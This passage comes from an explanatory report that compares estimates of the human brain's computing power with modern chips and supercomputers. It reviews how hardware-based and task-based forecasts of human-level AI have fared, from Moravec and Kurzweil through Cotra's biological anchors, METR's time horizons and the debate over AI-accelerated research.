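| 4-bit, with many zeros to skip | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 50 |

The same chip therefore has either a thirtieth of a brain's computing power or 50 times a brain's, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Supercomputer rankings also depend on precision. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* reports that LineShine beat the American machine El Capitan to first place. On a benchmark that allows lower precision, however, it gives LineShine 7.92 exaflops and El Capitan 16.7.

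Low precision is probably the fairer comparison with a brain. Luo notes that most quantities in the nervous system, such as a neuron's firing rate, vary by a few per cent because of biological noise. Their precision is one part in 100 at best, which takes about seven bits to store. The brain can increase its precision by pooling neurons. If 100 neurons carry the same signal and each has independent errors of one part in 100, their average is accurate to about one part in 1,000. A computer could store that average as a single ten-bit number.

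However, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* points out that cutting precision can make AI models worse. AI chips also get much of their speed by applying the same operation to many pieces of data at once, which a program whose neurons fire rarely and at irregular times cannot always do.

### Memory, bandwidth and power

The next table adds memory, bandwidth and power to the comparison, and sets the brain beside one Rubin chip and the whole of LineShine.

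The brain's entries for memory and bandwidth assume that a computer would store one byte per synapse and read that byte each time a spike arrived. The chip's power use comes from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a study of how much machine thinking the world's energy could support. LineShine's totals are the memory and bandwidth that Dongarra (2026) reports for each processor, multiplied by the 45,360 processors in LineShine.

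| Measure | Human brain | Rubin chip | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (FLOP/s) | 10<sup>15</sup> (range 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>) | 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> at 64-bit, 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> at 4-bit | 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> at 64-bit |
| Memory (bytes) | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Memory bandwidth (bytes per second) | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
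| Power (watts) | 20 | 1,800 to 2,300 | 42 million |
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> (range 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>) | about 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> at 64-bit, 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> at 4-bit | 5.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> at 64-bit |

LineShine has far more speed, memory and bandwidth than the brain, but it also uses far more power. The Rubin chip exceeds the central estimate of the brain's speed at 16-bit precision or lower, but has far too little memory. As with the older V100, the number of chips needed would therefore depend on memory. Storing one byte per synapse would take about 350 to 3,500 Rubin chips, whose combined speed at 16-bit precision would be more than a thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate.

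LineShine has enough memory, but the table's bandwidth figure applies only to the fastest part, about 1.5 petabytes. Storing the synapses of one brain would fill about two-thirds of that, at the upper estimate of one petabyte.

Memory can also substitute for computation. In the extreme case, a machine could store the right response to every possible input in a giant look-up table. It would compute almost nothing, but the table would be impossibly large. Carlsmith excludes such cases by assuming that memory is plentiful but not unlimited, and notes that less extreme trade-offs may still make it hard to give one figure for speed.

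### Does the brain's energy efficiency matter?

The table's figure for the brain's efficiency is an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s divided by 20 watts, so it is just as uncertain as that estimate. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, it is about 300 times as efficient as a Rubin chip doing 4-bit arithmetic. If it performs the equivalent of 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, the chip is more efficient than the brain even at 16-bit precision.

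Sharma concludes that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as AI hardware running real workloads. This range assumes that the brain performs at least 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which excludes the lower half of Carlsmith's preferred range.

Some people see the brain's efficiency as a sign that machines with human abilities are a long way off. They argue that if the brain does on 20 watts what takes a computer kilowatts, it probably relies on principles engineers have yet to discover. Others reply that this confuses the quality of the hardware with knowing what to run on it. If a manufacturer announced transistors that used a tenth of the energy, hardly anyone would conclude that AI researchers had fewer discoveries left to make.

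The critics also point out that electricity is cheap. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average price that *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses, it would cost $4 an hour to run. At ten thousand times the brain's power, it would cost $40 an hour, more than many people earn. So unless the gap in power use is very large, energy use would not stop anyone from building one such machine, though the chips would cost extra.

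Efficiency matters much more to how many machines people could run. The world uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts of power. By Sharma's estimate, devoting all of it to computing at current efficiency would support about two billion brain-equivalents at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s each. That is a quarter of the number of people alive, whose brains together use less than 1% of that power. With Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain, the same power would support 20 billion brain-equivalents.

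The critics are therefore right that the brain's low energy use is weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to engineer. But an intelligent machine's energy use could still limit how widely people use it.

### Three recent estimates

Recent papers give figures for the brain's computing power that differ by a factor of more than 6,000. In August 2025, Ma and Guo calculated 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopted 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in January 2026, and Sharma adopted 10<sup>16</sup> in May.

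*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* takes its figure from Carlsmith and describes it as the computing power needed for brain-like competence "in a brain-like way". Carlsmith gives about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s as a best guess for running one type of brain model, but warns that this is not a unique equivalent to the brain. The paper divides the world's computing power by such benchmarks to estimate how many digital minds the world could support, so if a mind can run on less than the benchmark, the world could support more minds than the paper estimates.

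Sharma chooses 10<sup>16</sup>, the logarithmic midpoint of a range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. The low end counts only spikes crossing synapses. Adding dendritic processing, and then the slower effects of neuromodulators and glia, raises the figure. Sharma calls the result a deliberately rough yardstick, accurate to within a factor of ten, and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind.

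Ma and Guo propose that the brain stores information in "neural spheres", small groups of neurons that fire in long repeating patterns. They simulated such groups, most with ten neurons or fewer, and estimated how many different patterns the brain could hold.

The answer depends on how finely the brain can distinguish moments in time. Ma and Guo use the Planck time, 5.39 × 10<sup>-44</sup> seconds, which they treat as the physical limit. At that resolution, the timing of one spike within a 20-millisecond window carries about 138 bits, compared with about four at a resolution of one millisecond. They also assume that small groups combine into larger ones through several levels. From these assumptions, they calculate a total storage of 7.48 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes, or about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> bits.

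To turn storage into speed, they assume that the brain works through its entire memory every 50 milliseconds, and that each operation involves three 64-bit numbers, two going in and one coming out:

6 × 10<sup>19</sup> bits ÷ (3 × 64 bits × 0.05 seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s

Different assumptions give vastly different answers. Ma and Guo also give a conservative storage estimate of 8.24 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, which still uses the Planck time but leaves out the nested groups. With this estimate, the same formula gives about 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, close to Sharma's figure.

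Their second method is more conventional. They count 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike, roughly one for each synapse, and multiply by 86 billion neurons firing 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. This gives 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 1.72 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. But those are maximum firing rates, which the brain could not sustain on its energy supply. At one spike per second, the same method gives about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, within Carlsmith's range.

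Ma and Guo argue that physics supports their higher figure. They calculate from Landauer's principle that the brain would need at least 2.37 watts to perform 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. They estimate that it actually uses about three watts for computing and communication, which would make it 79% efficient. However, spikes release so much energy that the brain is very unlikely to be that close to Landauer's limit. The close match between the two power figures is also weak evidence because it depends on the same assumptions about timing and nesting.

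These three papers give different figures because one adopts an earlier judgement, one takes the middle of a range and one relies on an untested theory of memory. None of the figures is based on a new measurement of how much computation a brain performs.

### Who has to prove their case?

Many of these choices reflect a dispute between researchers who start from simple neuron models and those who start from the cell's full complexity. Each side places the burden of proof on the other, and Carlsmith warns that current neuroscience is unlikely to satisfy either.

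Limited tools are a large part of the problem. Neuroscientists cannot record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses and dendrites at once, so they cannot fully test whether a model turns inputs into outputs as the real cell does. The tasks they give laboratory animals are also simple, often a choice between two options. A model that captures everything needed for such a choice might still lack something the brain needs for reasoning or language.

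Those who assume that detail matters can say that the lack of evidence for it proves little. Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that neuroscientists tend not to study changes in ion channels because the techniques for measuring them are so poor. Researchers may also neglect complicated models because running them takes too much computing power.

The other side can reply that much of the detail in any cell keeps the cell alive and has nothing to do with thinking. They can add that, because simple models have partly succeeded, it would be unreasonable to include every molecule until somebody proves it irrelevant. The neuroscientist Markus Meister, whom Carlsmith places in this camp, accepted that the brain could in theory compute with circuits of proteins.

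Carlsmith suggests separating how scientists should do neuroscience from how people should bet on its findings. Scientists have good reason to keep investigating details that may turn out not to matter. But someone estimating the brain's computing power today cannot wait for the results, and should weight each possibility by the evidence. This is better for a forecast than assuming that the details do or don't matter until someone proves otherwise, which hides most of the uncertainty.

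It is also easier to show that some amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary. One working machine would prove that its own computing power was enough, however neurons work. To prove that an amount is necessary, someone would have to rule out every program that could work with less. Evidence that neurons are complicated cannot do this by itself, although it weakens estimates based on simple neurons.

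### What the figures can still be used for

The estimates can help show whether speed is likely to be an obstacle. LineShine's sustained speed is about 2,200 times the estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and 220 times the estimate of 10<sup>16</sup>. It is only about a third of Ma and Guo's figure, but LineShine exceeds that figure on the benchmark that allows lower precision. So although the three papers' estimates differ by a factor of thousands, the largest machines are fast enough by all three. These machines would fall short of the highest estimates, which Carlsmith considers unlikely.

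The figures are much less useful for counting how many minds a data centre could run. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt facility with 40,000 Rubin chips and a peak speed of 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That is enough for 160,000 brains at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, 16,000 at 10<sup>16</sup>, or about 26 by Ma and Guo's estimate. The chips have 12 petabytes of memory in total, enough to store only 12 different brains at one petabyte each. Copies of the same system could share much of that memory, so the number also depends on how different the minds are.

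Engineers can give a more definite answer if someone first specifies the model. Zanichelli and colleagues do this by choosing a type of neuron and synapse, counting the operations each needs, and multiplying by the number of each in the animal's brain. They count only the computation needed to run the finished model, leaving out the potentially large amount needed to fit it to experimental data. Engineers can use the result to determine what hardware the model needs, but not whether the model would think.

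## Did hardware comparisons predict when machines would match people?

Long before anyone agreed on a figure for the brain's speed, forecasters were using such figures to predict when machines would match people. They charted the computing power available each year, extended the trend, marked the brain's level on the chart and read off the year in which the trend reached it. If computers perform C operations per second today, the brain performs B, and computers double in speed every T years, they draw level after this many years:

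T × log<sub>2</sub>(B ÷ C)

The predicted date depends on the logarithm of B, so even a large error in B changes the date relatively little. If B is a hundred times too low, computers need fewer than seven extra doublings. That delays the date by about seven years if speeds double every 12 months, or about ten years if they double every 18 months.

### The forecasts of 1988 to 2005

Hans Moravec made the best-known early forecast in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second and expected a supercomputer to reach that by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

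Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used the comparison with the retina to raise his estimate for the brain to 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. He still expected cheap machines to match it sooner than he had before, in the 2020s, because computers were improving faster. Their capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

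Moravec thought price mattered more than the speed of the fastest machine. He expected the top supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to do what any person could do. Machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Reaching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10<sup>14</sup>, would take about six doublings, which put the date between 2004 and 2008. Reaching Bostrom's own upper estimate, 10<sup>17</sup>, would take about 16, which put it between 2015 and 2024. He expected leading AI laboratories to have comparable machines within another ten years. He argued that superhuman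 AI would probably follow within the first third of the 21st century, but warned that the doubling trend had little predictive power beyond about 15 years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil set the brain's level higher in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He predicted that a supercomputer would reach this speed by about 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2020. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the figure to 10<sup>16</sup> and kept similar dates for the hardware. Kurzweil allowed extra time for software and expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029. Bostrom (2009) describes the 2005 book's larger prediction, a technological "singularity" before the middle of the century, as an extrapolation of exponential trends in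 several areas of technology.

### What happened at those dates

The table compares the forecasts for supercomputers with the year the fastest machine on the TOP500 list first reached each speed. The comparison is rough because the forecasters counted instructions or "calculations" and the list uses 64-bit floating-point operations.

| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Expected date | Actual date |
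|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | 2010 | 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | by about 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower figure | 10<sup>14</sup> | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper figure | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2010 | 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10<sup>16</sup> | about 2010 | 2011 |

These forecasts predicted supercomputer speed very well. For his upper estimate, Bostrom had to predict more than 15 years ahead, further than he thought the trend was reliable, and a supercomputer still reached that speed on time.

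The forecasts for cheap computers were less accurate. NVIDIA's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for $999, performs about 5.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and up to 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> on 4-bit numbers if it can skip many zeros. Moravec's forecast of 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for $1,000 in the 2020s was therefore about right. Kurzweil's forecast of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> by 2020 was too high by at least a factor of ten, even compared with the card's 4-bit speed.

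But no machine had a person's general abilities in 2005, 2011 or 2018. When the K computer passed 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, nobody had a program that could use that speed to hold a conversation or learn an unfamiliar job.

### Does computing power set the pace?

The obvious objection to hardware comparisons is that a chart of computer speeds shows when computers could run a program as demanding as the brain, but not when anyone will write one.

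Bostrom accepted this and described how the software might be developed. He doubted that hand-entered knowledge would be enough, citing CYC, a project whose staff had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb. He expected machines to learn as children do, with a structure and learning rules borrowed from neuroscience. He thought backpropagation, the standard procedure for training artificial neural networks, worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. He was right that machines would have to learn but wrong about the method, because engineers have since used backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections.

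Moravec (1998) replied to the objection in *Power and Presence* by arguing that software follows hardware, so the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. His evidence came mostly from thirty years of computer vision. With 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line. With 10 MIPS it could track complex grey patches, as smart bombs do, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text also improved as computing power grew. At 10 MIPS they relied on hand-designed features, and at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

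Moravec also used this to explain why earlier promises about AI had not been kept. Computers had become far cheaper, but funding for AI research had shrunk, so researchers had worked with almost the same computing power for decades. On this account, progress was slow up to the 1990s because researchers could not afford more powerful machines.

The pattern is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moravec chose tasks that programmers had managed to solve, and programming methods were improving over the same period. In chess, for example, Moravec calculated that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain's figure. He took the close match as support for his estimate, since Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. In 2009, however, the program Pocket Fritz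 4 won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires while running on a mobile phone. It examined about 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Better software let a machine ten thousand times slower by that measure play at grandmaster level, so Deep Blue's speed was a poor guide to how much computation chess requires.

### From running a brain to training one

The early forecasts mostly compared the brain with running compute, the computation needed to operate a finished system. If engineers create the system by training it, they also need training compute, which is usually far greater. Moravec anticipated the difference in 1998. He suggested that large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would do the learning, and the results would then be copied into many cheap machines. But he based his forecast on the speed of the cheap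 machines.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on training compute instead. "TAI" means transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The draft report grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also both advised Carlsmith.

Cotra estimated how much computation training such a system would take with 2020 methods. She then estimated how fast better methods would reduce that amount, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much developers would be willing to spend. For each year, the model gives the probability that the largest affordable training run is big enough.

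Nobody knew the amount required in 2020, so Cotra took six guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Basis for the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with hours or days at a time | 30% |
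| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with weeks to years at a time | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all the nervous systems in our ancestry did, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were much too low.

The "horizon" is how long a system has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A program that predicts the next word can be scored immediately, while one that runs a company may have to wait years. Training compute is roughly the running compute multiplied by the length of each example and the number of examples. Suppose a network uses 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s and needs 10<sup>14</sup> examples. Training takes 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP if each example lasts ten seconds, and almost 10<sup>35</sup> if each lasts a day. The horizon therefore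 affects the result as much as any assumption about neurons does.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from the early 2050s to about 2040. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and by November 2026 she was considering much earlier dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as writing that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

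### The lifetime anchor, worked through

A billion seconds is about 32 years. With Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the computation a person's brain performs in growing up is:

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Carlsmith's preferred range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s gives 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A common rule for language models allows about six operations per adjustable number for every word fragment in the training data. Google's PaLM had 540 billion such numbers and learned from 780 billion fragments:

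6 × 5.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

So by 2022 a training run had passed the central figure for a human lifetime. In 2024 Meta reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train Llama 3.1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2025. That is 500 lifetimes at the central figure, or five at the top of Carlsmith's range. Leading developers rarely publish such numbers, so the largest runs of 2026 may have used much more.

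Training compute also helps explain why so little happened when supercomputers reached the brain's speed. The table shows how long several machines would take to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations running without interruption. The supercomputers' times are based on their benchmark speeds. The last row uses the peak 16-bit speed of the 40,000-chip facility that NVIDIA describes, so real training there would take longer.

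| Machine | Operations per second | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer of 1997 | 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 21,000 years |
| K computer, 2011 | 1.05 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 3 years |
| Fastest supercomputer of mid-2018 | 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 3 months |
| LineShine, 2026 | 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 5 days |
| Facility with 40,000 Rubin chips | 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | under 2 hours |

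In 2011 the K computer could perform ten times as many operations per second as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. But a single training run on the scale of a human lifetime would have taken the whole machine three years, and researchers need many runs to find a method that works. By this measure hardware was still a serious obstacle in 2011, although according to Moravec's chart it had stopped being one years earlier.

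The lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which has already shaped the structure of a newborn's brain and its ways of learning. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight, and PaLM did not match a person although its training passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The figure is more useful as a rough lower guide to the scale of training needed than as the amount at which machines would match people.

### Yudkowsky's critique and the replies

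In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked all forecasts of this kind in an essay called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation in such different ways that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. For example, he said, nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses.

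Yudkowsky also argued that the amount of computation required depends on what people know and falls with each discovery, so there is no fixed level to mark on a chart. Cotra's model assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubted that a steady rate could represent discoveries that replace one method with another, and suspected that a date around 2050 was too late.

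The essay also pointed to the record of earlier forecasts. In 1988 Moravec's method gave a date of 2010, and in 2020 Cotra's gave one about 30 years away. Yudkowsky cited an old joke among forecasters that strong AI is always 30 years away. A contributor to the discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* agrees that Open Philanthropy's view around 2020 amounted to a median of about 30 years, but recalls that its other reports on the subject gave quite different figures.

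Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific weaknesses sceptics had raised but still defended the approach. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the approach's value lay in setting limits on the date. If developers could eventually afford to train a transformative system by a known but wasteful method, a better method would only bring the date forward. This is a sensible way to use the estimate, provided the known method would work at all. It also means that a median in the 2050s should have been a warning that AI might come sooner.

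Machines will probably match people sooner than the 2050s, the date forecast in Cotra's Bio Anchors report. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander finds that most of the report's disputed assumptions held up. Cotra had expected larger training runs to keep producing more capable systems, and they did. But Alexander no longer considers the 2050s date plausible, and says the current debate ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

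Part of the error lay in the assumed rate at which methods improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 500 over six years, compared with a factor of about five if it halves every two and a half years, the middle of Cotra's range. A perfect measurement of the brain's FLOP/s would not have corrected this hundredfold difference.

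Yudkowsky was therefore right that software progress could make a forecast date based on biology much too late. The claim that you can learn almost nothing from hardware comparisons is harder to defend, because they led Cotra to expect that spending on training would be decisive, which most rival forecasters missed.

### Measuring tasks instead of brains

Forecasters now rely more on tests of what AI systems can do, which require no estimate of the brain's speed. In the most influential test, METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2025 the best models' horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

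Growth has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold a year and would go from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years.

This is still the old method of extending a trend line to a chosen threshold. The line now tracks performance, which is a great improvement, but someone still has to decide which time horizon would count as matching a person. The measurements are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread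 between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which at the current pace would shift a forecast by only about four months. A larger worry, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time.

Performance also depends heavily on whether a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error if they can score each attempt quickly. This is much harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

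OpenAI's internal figures are lower too. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. These rates suggest a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure, although the tasks and the ways of judging success differ. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run and serve models.

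*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) concludes from such data that extrapolating METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real work. A constant tenfold gap would delay a forecast by about a year at METR's growth rate, but Naam argues that the gap is widening. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which would mean a far longer delay. These data cover only four months at one company, but they come from the kind of work that the forecasts are about.

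### Will AI speed up its own development?

Extending a trend may also give too late a date if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating this and reported on 5 November 2026 that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years. They attributed most of the increase to help from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how well the data support the conclusion.

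Later that month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel restated the case for early dates in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He expects superintelligence by 2030. For the previous year and a half, he had argued that AI models lacked basic learning abilities and that this limited their usefulness at work.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

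Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about what Erdil calls a "software-only singularity". Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. AIs doing research find ways to use these more efficiently, which makes the AIs better at research, and they find further improvements. If each round of improvement comes more easily than the last, the company might make ten years of progress in six months. If good ideas get harder to find faster than the AIs get better at finding them, or if testing ideas takes too many chips, progress soon slows again. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect acceleration. Kokotajlo expects it, and thinks it would quickly remove current weaknesses such as the models' need for huge amounts of data.

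METR's finding at Anthropic supports Kokotajlo's claim that the loop has begun. It is much weaker evidence that the loop would continue with a fixed stock of chips, since a doubling of speed so far is compatible with either outcome. Erdil's own expectations for 2027 are high, and include AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

### Which parts of the hardware argument hold up?

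Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil forecast computer speeds well, but their method failed as a way to predict when human-level AI would arrive. A machine as fast as a brain is of little use without a program, and producing that program by training takes far more computation than running it.

Moravec's broader claim that computing power sets the pace has held up better. Modern AI depends on training runs that would have taken the best computers of 1997 thousands of years, so the same methods could not have produced it then, however cleverly they were applied. But software also affects the pace. Pocket Fritz and the rapid fall in the computation that language models need are both examples of software reducing the hardware requirement by factors of hundreds or thousands, which is as large as the uncertainty in most estimates of the brain's computing power.

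Erdil and Kokotajlo are debating a newer version of Moravec's claim. If Erdil is right, progress will continue to depend on how fast companies can build and power more chips, and hardware-based forecasts will remain useful. If Kokotajlo is right, AI could improve enormously on existing chips, and forecasters would get almost no warning from a chart of computing power.

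## Can human cognition be written down as rules?

Faster computers still need programs. For the first half-century of AI, most researchers hoped to write these programs themselves, by working out what the mind does and stating it as rules. In August 1955, four of them proposed a two-month, ten-person study at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name and based the study on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

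The proposal already identified the major obstacle as "our inability to write programs" that made full use of existing machines. It acknowledged that those machines might also lack the speed and memory for many of the brain's higher functions.

People who doubt the conjecture may mean that experts cannot state the rules they follow, that no such rules exist, or that the rules exist but are too many for people to write down. Each claim needs different evidence. If experts cannot state their rules, a scientist might still find them by experiment. If there are no rules, no method can find them. If there are too many for people to write down, a machine might be able to collect them.

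### The symbol system hypothesis

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture published in 1976, Newell and Simon (1975) made the conjecture more specific. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that creates, copies, alters and destroys expressions, which are structures made of symbols. A symbol is a physical pattern, such as an electrical state in a computer's memory. An expression can stand for an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. It can also stand for a process that the system can carry out.

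Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will prove to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to act as intelligently as a human being.

Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled work and played chess against serious amateurs. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers had recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems and written programs that modelled their behaviour. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of any equally specific rival theory as support. They stressed that the hypothesis could be false and that only evidence could decide it.

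The programs were weak evidence for general intelligence, because each new kind of task needed substantial programming of its own. The hypothesis also does not specify who organises the system, so it could be true even if no human could ever write the rules.

### Turing's traffic lights

The mathematician Alan Turing had considered the case against written rules 25 years earlier. Turing (1950) took the example of a driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones. If a fault makes both lights appear together, the driver may decide it is safest to stop, but that decision may cause further difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

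It does not follow from this that human beings are not machines, although some people concluded that it does. As Turing reconstructed their argument, a person who lived by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine, but there are no such rules, so people cannot be machines. The same reasoning would show that a cat is not an animal, because every dog is an animal and a cat is not a dog.

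Turing suspected that the argument also confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person could be a machine by obeying a complete set of laws of behaviour, even without a complete set of rules of conduct. The local rules that a brain emulation would copy are laws of behaviour in this sense.

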